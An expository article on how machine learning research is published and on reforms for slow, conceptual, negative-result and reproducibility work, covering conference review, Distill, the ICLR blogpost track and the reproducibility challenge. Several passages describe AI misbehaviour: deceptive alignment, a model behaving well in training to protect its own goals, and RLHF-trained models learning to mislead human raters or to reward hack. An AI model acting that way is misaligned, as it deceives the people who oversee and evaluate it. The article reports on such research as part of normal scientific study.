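# Publication reforms for slow, conceptual and negative-result work in machine learning

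## How machine learning publishes, and which work fits badly

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at large annual conferences, and journals play a smaller part than in most sciences. The three most influential general conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Each has one submission deadline a year and sends papers to volunteer reviewers who look for new results. Since about 2017, researchers who found this too narrow have added other routes, including reviewed blog posts, workshops for failed experiments, a journal without deadlines and tracks for papers that argue for a view. These routes matter especially to AI safety research, which aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, because much of it is slow or consists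 mostly of argument.

### From deadline to decision

The conference cycle is the yearly round of deadline, review, decision and meeting. ICML's 2026 cycle is a fairly typical example. Authors had to register an abstract by 23 January and upload the full paper by 28 January, with no extensions. The paper could be up to eight pages long, plus references and appendices of any length. Organisers reject papers that break the rules before any reviewer reads them, which is called desk rejection.

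Review is double-blind, so authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. An area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of papers and recommends whether to accept them, checks that each paper has suitable reviewers. ICML aimed for four reviewers per paper, required at least three good reviews, and gave reviewers four weeks. Reviewers graded soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4, then gave an overall recommendation from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). In late March the authors could reply, the reviewers could answer, and the authors could reply once more, with a cap of 5,000 characters each time. The reviewers and area chair then discussed the paper privately. Decisions went out on 30 April, 92 days after the deadline, and the conference met in Seoul in July.

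Researchers whose papers are rejected seldom wait a year to try again, because one conference's deadline often falls soon after another's decisions. ICLR is due to announce decisions for its 2027 meeting on 16 December 2026, and ICML's next submission deadline is 22 January, five weeks later. The habit is old. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) searched for the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found 680 of them, 427 in other venues. The largest group, 72 papers, had gone to AAAI, whose deadline fell six days after the NeurIPS decisions.

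In most sciences, researchers preview their work in a conference talk and publish it in a journal, but in computer science the conference paper is usually the publication itself. ICML publishes accepted papers in a proceedings series, forbids authors to submit the same work to a journal in parallel, and since 2026 has let authors skip the meeting and keep the publication. Researchers' careers depend on these publications. In explaining their rules for 2027, ICLR's organisers say that one purpose of peer review is to help institutions allocate jobs, tenure, grants and computing time, since the real impact of research often takes years to appear. Cortes and Lawrence write that companies have also begun to count papers at top conferences in performance reviews, and they warn against the practice.

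Machine learning publishing relies on two websites, arXiv and OpenReview. Authors post papers without peer review on arXiv, a free public server, and both ICML and ICLR allow this while a paper is under review. Other researchers can read and cite a paper months before any decision, so the conference mostly adds a stamp of approval and some attention. Posting also weakens double-blind review, since a reviewer can search for the title. Authors submit papers on OpenReview and debate them there with reviewers. ICLR keeps every submission and its reviews public on the site, and adds the authors' names at the end of the process, even to rejected papers. ICML publishes the reviews of accepted papers and lets authors choose whether to make the reviews of rejected ones public.

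### Three kinds of work that fit badly

Long-horizon work is research that needs longer than one conference cycle to produce a publishable result. An example from safety research is the search for "heuristic arguments" at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The aim is to explain mathematically why a neural network behaves as it does, well enough to flag when it might start behaving differently. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out the problem in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022) and left the solution to later work. Regular conference deadlines put researchers on such projects at a disadvantage. They can submit in year three, but by then a colleague with shorter projects will have had several chances to publish. ICLR's organisers seem to recognise the problem, since their 2027 call tells experienced authors that "what we want most is your slow science".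 They do not say how researchers should fill the gap in their CVs in the meantime.

Conceptual work is research whose main product is a definition, a framework or an argument. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019), a well-known example in safety, argued that training could produce a model with goals of its own, and that such a model might behave well during training in order to protect those goals, a possibility the paper named deceptive alignment. It reported no experiments. An eight-page limit leaves such work little room for definitions and answers to objections. Suitable reviewers are also lacking. ICML asks for claims backed by "reproducible experiments and/or sound theoretical analysis", and it is unclear how a reviewer should apply that to an argument about systems nobody has built yet. ICML also requires most submissions to supply an author as a reviewer, so the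 reviewers are largely people who write ordinary papers. The 2014 NeurIPS instructions contrasted position papers, which argue for a view about what should be done, with complete work, asking reviewers to consider whether a submission was "a complete piece of work, or merely a position paper".

A negative result is a finding that a method, hypothesis or published claim does not hold. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported one in a blog post about sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for picking out readable features inside a model. On unfamiliar data, the tool did worse than a simple linear classifier at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The demand for novelty is the obstacle for this kind of work, although the written rules are more accommodating than their reputation suggests. ICML tells reviewers that originality does not require a new method and that fresh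 insight from testing existing ones is equally valuable. *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (Voss, 2026) reports that NeurIPS went further in 2026 by having authors pick a contribution type, giving negative results a recognised place, and having reviewers judge novelty relative to the type. However, ICLR's organisers say reviewers judge significance by whether a finding is "new, unexpected, and important", and they call that judgement entirely subjective. A reviewer who never expected a method to work may therefore consider its failure insignificant.

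### What averaging does to a contested argument

Reviewers who disagree about an argument's premise may still disagree after the authors reply, and no extra experiment will settle the question. Their disagreement matters because of how review scores are combined.

On the ten-point scale that NeurIPS used in 2014, reviewers gave a 9 if they would fight for acceptance, a 7 if they voted to accept but "would not be upset" by a rejection, and a 2 if they would fight for rejection. Suppose a paper on deceptive alignment gets 9, 9 and 2, an average of 6.7, because two reviewers think the argument is important and the third rejects its starting point. A competent paper on a faster training method that gets three 7s ranks higher, with an average of 7.0, even though none of its reviewers would be upset if it were rejected.

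The reviewer who gave the 2 may be the only one who spotted a fatal error. It is the area chair's job to find out, and ICML tells area chairs to work from the content of the reviews and not just from average scores. Even so, decisions follow the average closely. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) fitted a model to 28,476 ICLR decisions using little more than each paper's mean score, the spread of its scores and the year. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the model ranks the accepted one higher about 93% of the time. A wide spread lowers the odds of acceptance a little further, but most of the harm to the 9, 9, 2 paper comes from its lower mean. By Huang's figures, the disagreement between its reviewers would hurt its chances about as much as taking another 0.15 of a point off the mean, though this is approximate because the scales differ.

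The same average reviewer score can also lead to different decisions in different subjects. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, sorted 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 into 219 topics. Among papers scoring close to 5.0, the five most successful topics had an average acceptance rate of 52.6% and the five least successful 6.6%. Those are the extremes; in 2026 the median gap between two topics at that score was about six percentage points. The data don't show whether area chairs were sensibly correcting for harsh reviewers or favouring fashionable topics. Because the topics are technical subjects, such as graph neural networks and test-time scaling, the comparison also doesn't show how papers based on arguments fare against papers based on experiments.

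### The consistency experiments

NeurIPS has twice measured how much a decision depends on who reviews the paper. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, then its programme chairs, randomly divided the reviewers into two committees and gave about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to both. The committees worked independently. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, they disagreed on 43, or 25.9%. Both accepted 22 and both rejected 101, so each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Committees deciding at random with the same acceptance rate would have disagreed on about 36% of papers, so the real committees did only modestly better than chance.

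Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the disagreement to the scores. They modeled each score as the sum of the quality all reviewers see in a paper (fitted variance 1.28), the reviewer's general leniency (0.24), and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper (1.27). With leniency removed, about half of the variation in scores is opinion that the other reviewers do not share.

The 2021 repeat was larger, with 882 papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, reported that the committees disagreed on 203 papers (23.0%) and that a rerun would again replace about half of the accepted list. Huang points out that authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers from both committees, so the committees could not disagree on them. Excluding those papers raises the disagreement rate to 26.6%, close to the 2014 rate.

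Huang, writing in October 2026, counts these two experiments as the only direct measurements. Huang's simulation, based on nine years of public ICLR reviews, suggests that a second committee would reverse 20 to 25% of decisions, with no robust trend over time. That range is probably too low, because with four reviewers per paper and NeurIPS's 2021 acceptance rate, the simulation gives 21.9%, while the actual figure was 26.6%. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) has a cruder measure from 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When independent reviewers compared pairs of papers, they agreed 61% of the time.

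Noise like this can help an unusual paper. Cortes and Lawrence argue that if committees must make mistakes, they should make different ones, because consistent mistakes could shut out one type of paper every time. An author who was unlucky can resubmit in five weeks. But reviewers may share a prejudice against conceptual and negative-result work. If so, the second committee would reject the paper too, and in a consistency experiment that agreement would count in the conference's favour.

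High review scores are also a poor guide to which papers will matter. Among papers accepted in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation between scores and citations seven years later. Scores predicted citations somewhat better among rejected papers, one of which had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

### More places, fewer reviewers to go round

The main track, the part of a conference that takes ordinary research papers, has grown very fast. The table draws on ICML's *Fact Sheets* (2024, 2025, 2026), except for the 2026 reviewer count, which comes from *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026). The submission totals for 2024 and 2025 are estimates from the acceptance rates.

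| ICML main track | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 9,500 | 2,610 | 27.5% | 7,474 |
| 2025 | about 12,100 | 3,260 | 27% | 10,943 |
| 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% | over 17,000 |

A shortage of reviewers is a better explanation than a shortage of places for why slow or argumentative work stays out of machine learning conferences. ICML accepted two and a half times as many papers in 2026 as in 2024. Its submissions doubled between 2025 and 2026, while its number of reviewers grew by a little over half. At four reviews per paper, each reviewer would have nearly six papers, whereas no NeurIPS reviewer in 2014 had more than five. At ICLR 2026, about a fifth of submissions had no author qualified to review in return. Su and Su's *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* describes how this can become a cycle, in which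 noisy scores lead authors to submit more borderline papers in the hope of getting lucky, and those papers need reviewing too. A reviewer with six papers and four weeks has little time for a long argument in an unfamiliar style.

The first test of a reform is therefore which obstacles it removes (deadline, page limit, demand for novelty or lack of suitable reviewers) and which it leaves. Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), a journal that has taken papers all year round since 2022, has no deadline, but an argument sent there still needs someone able to judge it. ICML's position-paper track, open since 2024, does not require a new technical result but still has a yearly deadline. The second test is whether hiring committees, funders and other researchers treat a paper from the new venue as they would one from the main track. If they do not, a young researcher still has good reason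 to avoid slow or purely argumentative projects.

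## Reviewed explanatory writing: Distill and the ICLR blogpost track, 2017 to 2026

The demand for novelty also makes explanatory writing harder to publish. A researcher who works out what a confusing result means and explains it clearly may have no new method to show a reviewer. The online journal Distill peer-reviewed this kind of writing from 2017 until 2021, and ICLR has done so since 2022 through its blog post track.

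### How Distill worked

Nielsen (2017) announced the journal in *Distill* itself in March 2017, complaining that academic publishing still relied on PDFs almost thirty years after the web arrived. He wanted articles that let readers operate a machine learning model themselves. Some researchers were already building such things, but they often got no credit unless they also wrote a conventional "proxy paper". Distill's *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid* proposed that a journal publish the interactive article itself, so that it counted as a real publication. It also attributed rushed and unreadable papers to conference deadlines.

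Distill judged articles on three criteria. An article had to advance the research community's discussion, though a new perspective on known results could be enough. It had to communicate extremely well. Its broad claims had to match its results, and it had to state any weaknesses openly. The journal had no length limit and accepted tutorials, reviews and occasional non-technical essays as well as new research.

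Distill authors wrote each article as a web page and shared its files with the editors on GitHub. An editor took one to four weeks to decide whether the article was a plausible fit, and peer review took another one to three months. Reviewers posted their comments on GitHub, and the journal made them public if it published the article. Readers could still file objections after publication, and Distill might display a serious one in the margin if the author ignored it. Distill warned authors that a good article often took more than 100 hours to write and illustrate.

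Few people managed to publish in Distill. Its front page lists 30 pieces, excluding editorial notices and counting each multi-article "thread" once. Many of them are about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network. *Feature Visualization* explained how networks build up their understanding of images, and *Activation Atlas* mapped millions of a network's internal activations. Other interpretability pieces include *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, *Understanding RL Vision* and *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*.

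Distill's most ambitious project was the Circuits thread, which ran from March 2020 to April 2021. In it, researchers studied what they could learn by putting heavy effort into reverse engineering a single network. The opening article, *Zoom in* (Olah et al., 2020), claimed that networks contain meaningful features, that interpretable circuits connect those features, and that similar features and circuits appear in different models. These claims were more a research agenda than a finished result, and the thread let the group publish the supporting work in instalments over a year. This was about as close as any reviewed machine learning venue had come to accommodating long-term research.

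Distill also published arguments. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued that training AI to do what humans want requires studying humans. Another article collected six outside comments on a disputed paper about adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), with the original authors' replies.

However, much of this space went to insiders. Chris Olah, one of the editors, wrote or co-wrote 12 of the 30 pieces, including every interpretability article named above.

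### Why the editors stopped

In July 2021 Distill (2021) announced a one-year break, which became indefinite. The editors had founded the journal believing that formal publication would bring credit, and that credit would bring more explanatory writing. After four years they no longer believed either. Open-minded institutions seemed to take good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and the journal's existence did not sway conservative ones. The editors thought that the effort involved and the rarity of combined scientific and design skill held authors back, rather than the lack of a venue.

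Running a journal also got in the way of what the editors did best. For some early articles, they gave more than 50 hours of help with diagrams and prose, then had to decide whether to accept the article. Some of this help amounted to co-authorship, which authors offered, but an editor who accepted could no longer judge the article independently. Critics also complained about the number of articles by editors. An outside "acting editor" took over when there was a conflict of interest, but the editors still held back several of their own articles that they thought readers would value.

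Several of the volunteers burned out. Reviews slowed until they took about as long as an ordinary journal's, and the editors doubted that the process was still worth the authors' time. They recommended that most authors publish on their own websites. Interpretability researchers did so with the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of web articles on language models, and they credit the Distill thread as its inspiration.

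Self-publication suits a team whose employer already values the work. It is less useful to a doctoral student who needs a line on a CV, and the founders of the ICLR track had that kind of author in mind.

### The ICLR blogpost track

Bubeck, Dobre and colleagues argued for the track in *Blog Posts as Conference Contributions* in September 2021, two months after Distill stopped. They observed that most well-known research blogs belonged to established researchers or to companies with teams of writers and designers. A junior researcher with one good post had no audience for it and no professional reason to write it, and a conference could provide both. They also wanted to avoid articles that took 100 hours to produce, as Distill's had, so they restricted authors to Markdown, a simple text format that handles equations, images and video but not elaborate interactive graphics.

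ICLR's first call asked for posts about papers it had published. Its conflict-of-interest rule barred people from writing about their own papers or those of recent collaborators or colleagues at the same institution. Review was double-blind, and the discussed paper's authors could comment alongside the reviewers but had no vote. Posts had no word limit and could include opinions, but a post was not to be "a review or provide a value judgment on the paper", an odd restriction for a track that also invited bloggers to point out shortcomings.

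The organisers have since loosened most of these rules. ICLR's *Call for blogposts* has, since 2023, only required authors to declare a conflict of interest, and reviewers then judge whether the post is critical and objective enough. Authors still may not use a post to advertise their own or their lab's past publications, so someone revisiting their own paper must have something critical to say. The 2023 rules also relaxed anonymity, as authors now submit an anonymised post through a public GitHub site, where a determined reviewer could look up who uploaded it.

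The subject matter widened too. ICLR's 2024 call admitted posts about papers from other leading conferences. The 2025 call no longer required posts to be about a particular paper, and invited new perspectives on existing ideas, discussions of problems such as reproducibility, analyses of AI's effects on society, and "cool research ideas that you tried but did not work out". The 2026 call kept that list, accepted HTML as well as Markdown, and excluded "politically motivated" posts. The call doesn't define that phrase, so an author with an argument about AI regulation could worry that it would be excluded.

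Reviewers look for clear exposition, new theoretical or practical insight, and reproductions or extensions of experiments. Novelty also counts, and it can come from a new way of understanding an old result. Accepted posts go on the track's website, and authors can present them as posters at the meeting. Under the 2022 call, posts were proceedings of the blog track with their own citation format, so they are formal publications but not main-track ICLR papers.

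The figures below come from ICLR (2024) for the first and third years, ICLR's *Announcing Accepted Blogposts* for 2025, and the posts listed in ICLR's *BlogTrack 2026*. Dashes mark totals missing from these pages.

| Year | Submissions | Accepted | What a post could discuss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | over 60 | 20 | A paper published at ICLR |
| 2023 | – | – | A paper published at ICLR |
| 2024 | – | 22 | A paper from any leading venue |
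| 2025 | 96 | 48 | Five broad kinds of topic, no paper required |
| 2026 | – | 58 | The same five kinds |

The ICLR blogpost track is growing, but it is still tiny compared with the main track, which accepts thousands of papers. The blogpost track accepted half of its submissions in 2025, up from at most a third in 2022.

Under the wider rules, the track has accepted some plainly conceptual work. In 2026 Eric Elmoznino and Guillaume Lajoie developed a mathematical definition of compositional structure in a 63-minute post, and Anna Rogers argued that language models may owe their success to human data and not just to computing power. The track has also accepted what look like ordinary papers in another format. One 2026 post introduced a simple recipe for training small reasoning models and reported state-of-the-art scores on nine mathematics benchmarks. The invitation to write about failed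 ideas has had less effect. Judging by the abstracts, none of the 58 posts is mainly about the failure of its authors' own idea. The closest is a study of attacks on language classifiers, and its main finding is the opposite of its initial hypothesis.

### A post that explains

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) revisits a result from the previous year. Park and colleagues had given language models a long list of words ordered by a random walk on a hidden graph, so each word was a neighbour of the one before. The models learned to continue the walk with valid steps, and their internal representations of the words came to be arranged like the graph. This suggests that a model first builds an internal map of the graph and then uses it to choose the next word.

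Arditi offers a simpler explanation based on induction circuits. These are groups of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. If B came after A earlier in the text, these circuits predict B the next time A appears. For example, if the walk once went from "lamp" to "river", they predict "river" at the next "lamp". That step must be valid because the walk only moves between neighbours, so the model can predict it without a map. When Arditi disabled the heads in these circuits, performance fell substantially more than when he disabled random heads.

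Induction circuits can explain the map-like picture. Some of their heads mix each word's representation with that of the word before it, which in a random walk is always a neighbour. After mixing, "lamp" and "river" each contain a little of the other, so neighbouring words become more alike. When Arditi applied a single round of this mixing to random representations and plotted them in two dimensions with principal component analysis, a standard technique for simplifying such data, the graph appeared in the plot.

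Disabling the heads provides stronger evidence than the simulation. It shows that the model relies on them for the task, while the simulation shows only that mixing could produce the picture, not that it is the whole cause inside a real model. Even so, the post is a useful warning for safety researchers who hope to learn what a model is doing by inspecting its representations, since a striking structure may be a side effect. A runner-up for best post in 2025 made a similar point, that some of the geometry recently found in language models arises trivially in high-dimensional spaces.

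The blog track let Arditi answer one question about someone else's result without adding a new method. A main-track paper could have contained the same material, but his central finding is that a mechanism described in 2022 is sufficient, and an author competing on novelty would have had good reason to add a method or not pursue the question.

### A post that criticises

The second example is a safety paper that ICLR published in 2025. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. A model trained this way might learn to sound right instead of being right. The experimenters gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems, then compared their verdicts with the correct ones. After RLHF, the models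 were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the original paper's code and concluded that major bugs may account for a significant portion of its findings. The bugs made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The three researchers fixed the problems in one experiment, reran it, and found no evidence for the original claim.

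Chandna and colleagues think that, in theory, training on human approval clearly gives models an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in practice. They dispute only whether this paper demonstrated it. One corrected experiment doesn't settle the others, and failing to find an effect is weaker than showing there is none, but the correction does weaken the case for citing the paper as experimental proof. A version of the post on LessWrong, a forum popular with safety researchers, adds that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 later found truncated inputs and further possible bugs in the code, which the note's author had not checked.

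The post's contribution was an audit of the original paper, which had already passed main-track review. Reviewers there mostly judge the text, and these faults were in the code. Like a refutation paper, the post needed good reasons to doubt someone else's discovery but no positive discovery of its own. It would have been hard to reconcile with the 2022 ban on value judgements.

### Beyond PDF

Distill's format has returned in an ordinary journal. TMLR, which has no submission deadlines, said in its 2024 annual report that it was testing submissions in the form of web pages. It announced the result, Beyond PDF, on 25 November 2025 (TMLR, 2026). Authors can submit an article in HTML with interactive figures and videos, as well as equations and images.

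This revives Distill's central idea, that the interactive version should itself be the reviewed publication, with no separate paper standing in for it. But it drops Distill's most demanding requirement, outstanding communication. TMLR asks only whether a paper's claims have adequate support and would interest some of its readers, so no editor has to spend 50 hours helping an author meet Distill's standard. That should be easier to sustain, though it doesn't reduce the effort of building a good interactive article, which Distill's editors considered the main obstacle.

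### Do the posts earn credit?

One objection to these formats is that hiring committees give little weight to blog posts. Distill is the best evidence for this objection. The journal had peer review, a Google Scholar listing and tens of thousands of readers, but its editors concluded that journal status had made little difference to how institutions treated the work.

Bubeck and colleagues replied that Distill reached only the part of the field that already liked blog posts, because it stood apart from the big conferences. Machine learning researchers build their careers on conference papers, so a conference's endorsement should carry more weight with them than an independent journal's did.

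The reply is plausible and fits the growth in accepted posts, but the broader topics and lighter format could equally explain that growth. The 2026 list includes Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and Stefano Ermon, well-established researchers who hardly need the credit and presumably wanted readers. ICLR's 2026 track page still describes blog posts as less recognised than standard publications, but this is weak evidence because the organisers have reused the paragraph since 2021. A survey of hiring committees, or a comparison of the later careers of accepted and rejected authors, would be better evidence.

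For now, a post seems a reasonable choice for work that takes weeks to write up. Arditi answered a question in a 21-minute read, and an author who gets no formal credit for a post that size loses little. A post is a riskier choice for a three-year project. The track has removed the page limit and relaxed its demand for novelty, but it still has one deadline a year and no equivalent of the Distill thread, which let a group publish a long investigation in parts.

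## Reproducibility reports, 2018 to 2026

Chandna and colleagues published their audit of a safety paper as a blog post, but machine learning already had a way to publish such work. In a reproducibility report, researchers repeat a published study and say which findings they could reproduce. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) has invited such reports since 2018, and for most of that time it has relied on students to write them.

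### Ten weeks to check a paper

Joelle Pineau of McGill University in Montreal launched the challenge at ICLR 2018. *ICLR 2018 Reproducibility Challenge* gives practical reasons for starting there: ICLR's submissions were already public on OpenReview, and its calendar suited autumn courses. The organisers announced the challenge on 6 October 2017 and suggested finishing reports by 15 December. One McGill course made the challenge an assignment, and its *Project4 instructions* asked for a written report, the code and a public review by midnight that day.

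Participants could pick any paper submitted to ICLR that year, and they did not have to repeat all of it. If the new method needed more computing power than they had, they could rerun only the baseline, the older or simpler method that the authors had compared it with. This is useful because researchers sometimes tune a baseline less carefully than their own method, which makes the new method look better than it is. Participants could run the authors' code or rebuild the method from the description in the paper. Rebuilding is harder, but it can expose mistakes that rerunning the code would repeat.

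A report had to set out the questions it tested, the experiments, the implementation details, and conclusions about what was reproducible. The organisers wanted to know which parts of a paper others could reproduce, and how many people and how much computing, time and correspondence with the authors this took, so they ruled out a simple pass or fail.

In that first year, the report served as a kind of peer review. Students posted it on OpenReview beside the official reviews, early enough for ICLR to consider it when deciding on the paper. Students who had spent weeks running the experiments could give the conference new information. A student who substantially improved a paper could become a co-author if the original authors requested it.

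### Publishing in ReScience C

A review on OpenReview counts for little as a publication, so the challenge partnered with ReScience C, an open, peer-reviewed journal for replications of computational studies from any science. The journal runs on GitHub, where authors publish each new implementation with explanations and tests.

Few students published a report at first. In *ICLR Reproducibility Challenge 2019*, Pineau, Sinha and colleagues (2019) counted 90 participating teams, of which 26 submitted a report and 4 had theirs published. The reviewers were anonymous but knew the authors' names. The published reports did more than compare numbers. For example, one team wrote a faster implementation of the method it was checking, and another examined whether an experimental choice had made comparisons with earlier work unfair.

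By the 2022 edition, reports were much more likely to be accepted. Sinha, Bleeker and colleagues (2023) accepted 45 of 74, and in *ML Reproducibility Challenge 2022* they attributed the higher rate to better methods and writing. The challenge now covered papers from many conferences and journals, but submissions had fallen from 102 the year before, and most participants were still students. The University of Amsterdam had built a course, FACT AI, around the challenge.

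In October 2023 the MLRC organisers published a list of problems with the challenge. Participants kept choosing papers that would run on a single ordinary graphics processor. Several teams often reproduced the same paper, probably because lecturers found it easier to assign one paper to many groups. The organisers had tried to prevent this in 2019 and 2020 by having teams register their choice in advance, but the logistics were too difficult. Because more than 90% of papers now came with code, many teams only ran it and checked that the numbers matched.

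Reviewing a report took about twice the usual work, because the reviewer also had to read the original paper. Many reviews were poor, even though nobody had more than two reports to judge. Few machine learning researchers knew ReScience C, and Google Scholar did not index it properly, so students could get little credit for good work because colleagues would not find it.

### The move to TMLR

According to TMLR, its partnership with the challenge began on 18 October 2023. Authors now submit their report to TMLR, which reviews it like any other paper, and the MLRC committee then briefly checks that it fits the challenge. This solved several problems, because TMLR had experienced reviewers, let authors reply to them, and was a journal that machine learning researchers already read.

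TMLR marks some accepted papers with a Reproducibility Certification, a label visible to readers and hiring committees. The journal also gives the label to papers that are not reproductions. In May 2026 TMLR gave it to a study of what makes planning with world models succeed, and a week later to a survey of robotics models.

The move also raised the bar for both quality and novelty. The organisers said they would discourage simple reproductions, which they considered useful but not valuable enough to the community. They preferred studies that covered several related papers or tested whether a claim extends to new data and models, and they noted that such results add novelty. So a careful rerun that only confirms a paper became hard to publish in the one venue that existed for it. It is odd for such a venue to favour novelty, but a report on one interpretability paper shows what the organisers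 had in mind.

### One report, from claim to correction

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu et al., 2024) studied what happens when a prompt contradicts a fact that a language model has learned. If the prompt states that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and then starts the same sentence again, the model can finish with "Rome", copied from the prompt, or "Paris", recalled from its training. The paper treated this as a competition between two mechanisms inside the model and identified a few attention heads as specialized for recalling the fact.

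Wiegman et al. (2025) experimented on those heads in *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. Boosting several of the recall heads at once could raise factual accuracy by more than their separate effects would suggest. Suppressing the copy heads, which repeat words from the prompt, raised accuracy further. These results supported the link between these heads and true answers.

However, Wiegman et al. concluded that the supposed recall heads instead regulate copying, reducing it when the prompt's statement is false and increasing it when the statement is true. Both explanations fit the basic observation, because a model that stops repeating "Rome" is more likely to say "Paris".

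The difference matters for making models more truthful by adjusting their internals. Strengthening the heads might improve the model's memory if they retrieved facts, but if they regulate copying, it should mainly help the model resist a misleading prompt and would presumably do little for a fact it never learned. Rerunning the original code and checking the numbers would not have raised this question, which supports the organisers' case for going further than the original paper.

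### What changed in 2026

NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announced in May 2026 that the challenge would be an official NeurIPS track. This was the first time reproducibility research had its own place inside a major machine learning conference, and the latest of several attempts to make the work more rewarding. Since 2022, authors had been able to present their reports as posters at NeurIPS through an arrangement for journal papers, and in 2025 the challenge held its own one-day conference at Princeton.

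NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* is more modest than the announcement. It describes the track as an experiment and specifies that its papers are not part of the NeurIPS proceedings. They remain TMLR papers, presented at NeurIPS much like other journal papers. TMLR still does the main reviewing. For the 2026 track, it had to accept a report by 30 September, with at most minor revisions. The MLRC committee then checked only whether the report suited the track and deserved a talk or a poster.

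An author who was already publishing in TMLR therefore gains no new kind of publication, but does gain attention and perhaps an award, which may still be worth having. MLRC (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, due to be presented in Sydney on 10 December, with a day of talks followed by an evening poster session.

The call is more open to plain confirmations than the 2023 rules were. It welcomes rigorous confirmations, partial replications and failures, and the announcement describes a well-documented failure as a genuine contribution. The awards partly reflect this, since one of the two Outstanding Paper Awards went to *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, a critical analysis of a popular way of choosing a language model's next word.

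Judging by their titles, four of the 16 papers are about interpretability. Two of these, by different teams, reproduce the same study, and two other teams reproduced the same paper on fairness. The duplication that the organisers complained about in 2023 continues, but it has some value, because readers have better grounds to trust a conclusion that two teams reached separately.

### Letting agents do the rerunning

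The Best Paper Award went to *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, by Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, which examined a random sample of 100 experimental papers from the NeurIPS 2025 main track. An AI agent compared each paper's claims with its code, and a second pass tried to refute the agent's objections. Of the 100 papers, 87 had code available, but only 8 had code the agent could find for every result it traced.

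The agent raised 609 discrepancies, typically seven per paper, and rated 388 of them as medium or high severity. Most were missing code or mismatches between what the paper described and what the code did. Eleven researchers checked 120 of the findings and judged 1.7% incorrect, or 10% if trivial complaints count as well. The agent therefore seldom raised false alarms, but the check didn't measure how many faults it missed. Missing code makes it hard for anyone outside the original team to check a result, but it doesn't mean the result is wrong.

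A larger and rougher effort ran outside the challenge in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) invited anyone to run a coding agent on an ICML paper and publish a logbook of the results for each claim. It offered $20 of computing credit to the first 750 people who asked, and an automated judge checked the logbooks. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants covered 2,226 papers in 19 days, about a third of those ICML had accepted.

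The agents verified at least one claim in 51% of those papers and fully reproduced 266, or 12%. They falsified or contested at least one claim in 23%. Many attempts on the remaining papers were inconclusive because files were missing or the test was too small. Separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and some supposed refutations were wrong. Still, the agents found real errors, including a flawed theorem about robustness, and some authors have begun to correct their papers.

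Numbers like these weaken the case for spending a student's term on a plain rerun, since an agent can now do much of that work for very little money. Abid still sees a need for people to spot flawed assumptions and interpret behaviour that emerges only over long runs. This is closer to what Wiegman et al. did than to checking that the numbers match.

### Which safety research this reaches

The format suits projects that a small team can finish in a few months on a modest budget. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024), which two teams chose in 2026, is close to ideal because a team could start on the science in the first week. It came with public code, separate files for generating its figures, fixed random seeds so that others could recreate the same training runs, and a promise to share the models that were expensive to train.

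Much safety research is harder to repeat. Wiegman et al. could adjust attention heads only because they had access to the model's internals, which outsiders lack for the leading closed models. Outsiders can repeat an experiment that uses only prompts, as long as the company still offers the same version, but they cannot repeat a frontier training run. Rerunning a baseline that needs little compute works for a paper about a faster algorithm, but it is weak evidence about a claim that only very capable models behave in a certain way.

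Prizes have done little to widen students' choice of papers to reproduce. In 2022 the data science platform Kaggle gave $500,000 of cloud computing credit to the challenge's best authors and reviewers, but they received it after finishing the work. The credit could pay for a later project, but what students chose to reproduce still depended on what they could afford beforehand.

The 2026 call covers claims published at leading conferences and journals since 2025. Read literally, it excludes reports that re-examine an influential result from 2022 or any of the many safety findings that companies publish only on their own websites. Such reports could still go to TMLR, but without the presentation at NeurIPS.

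Conceptual work such as *Risks from Learned Optimization* also falls outside the format, because it has no experiments to rerun. Someone who finds a flaw in an argument or a proof needs a venue that will publish the objection by itself. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) proposes a conference track that would do this.

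## Negative results, preregistration and refutations, 2020 to 2026

Nobody can reproduce or refute an unpublished result, and researchers publish failures much less often than successes. This is publication bias, which *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) defines as a study's results affecting its chance of publication.

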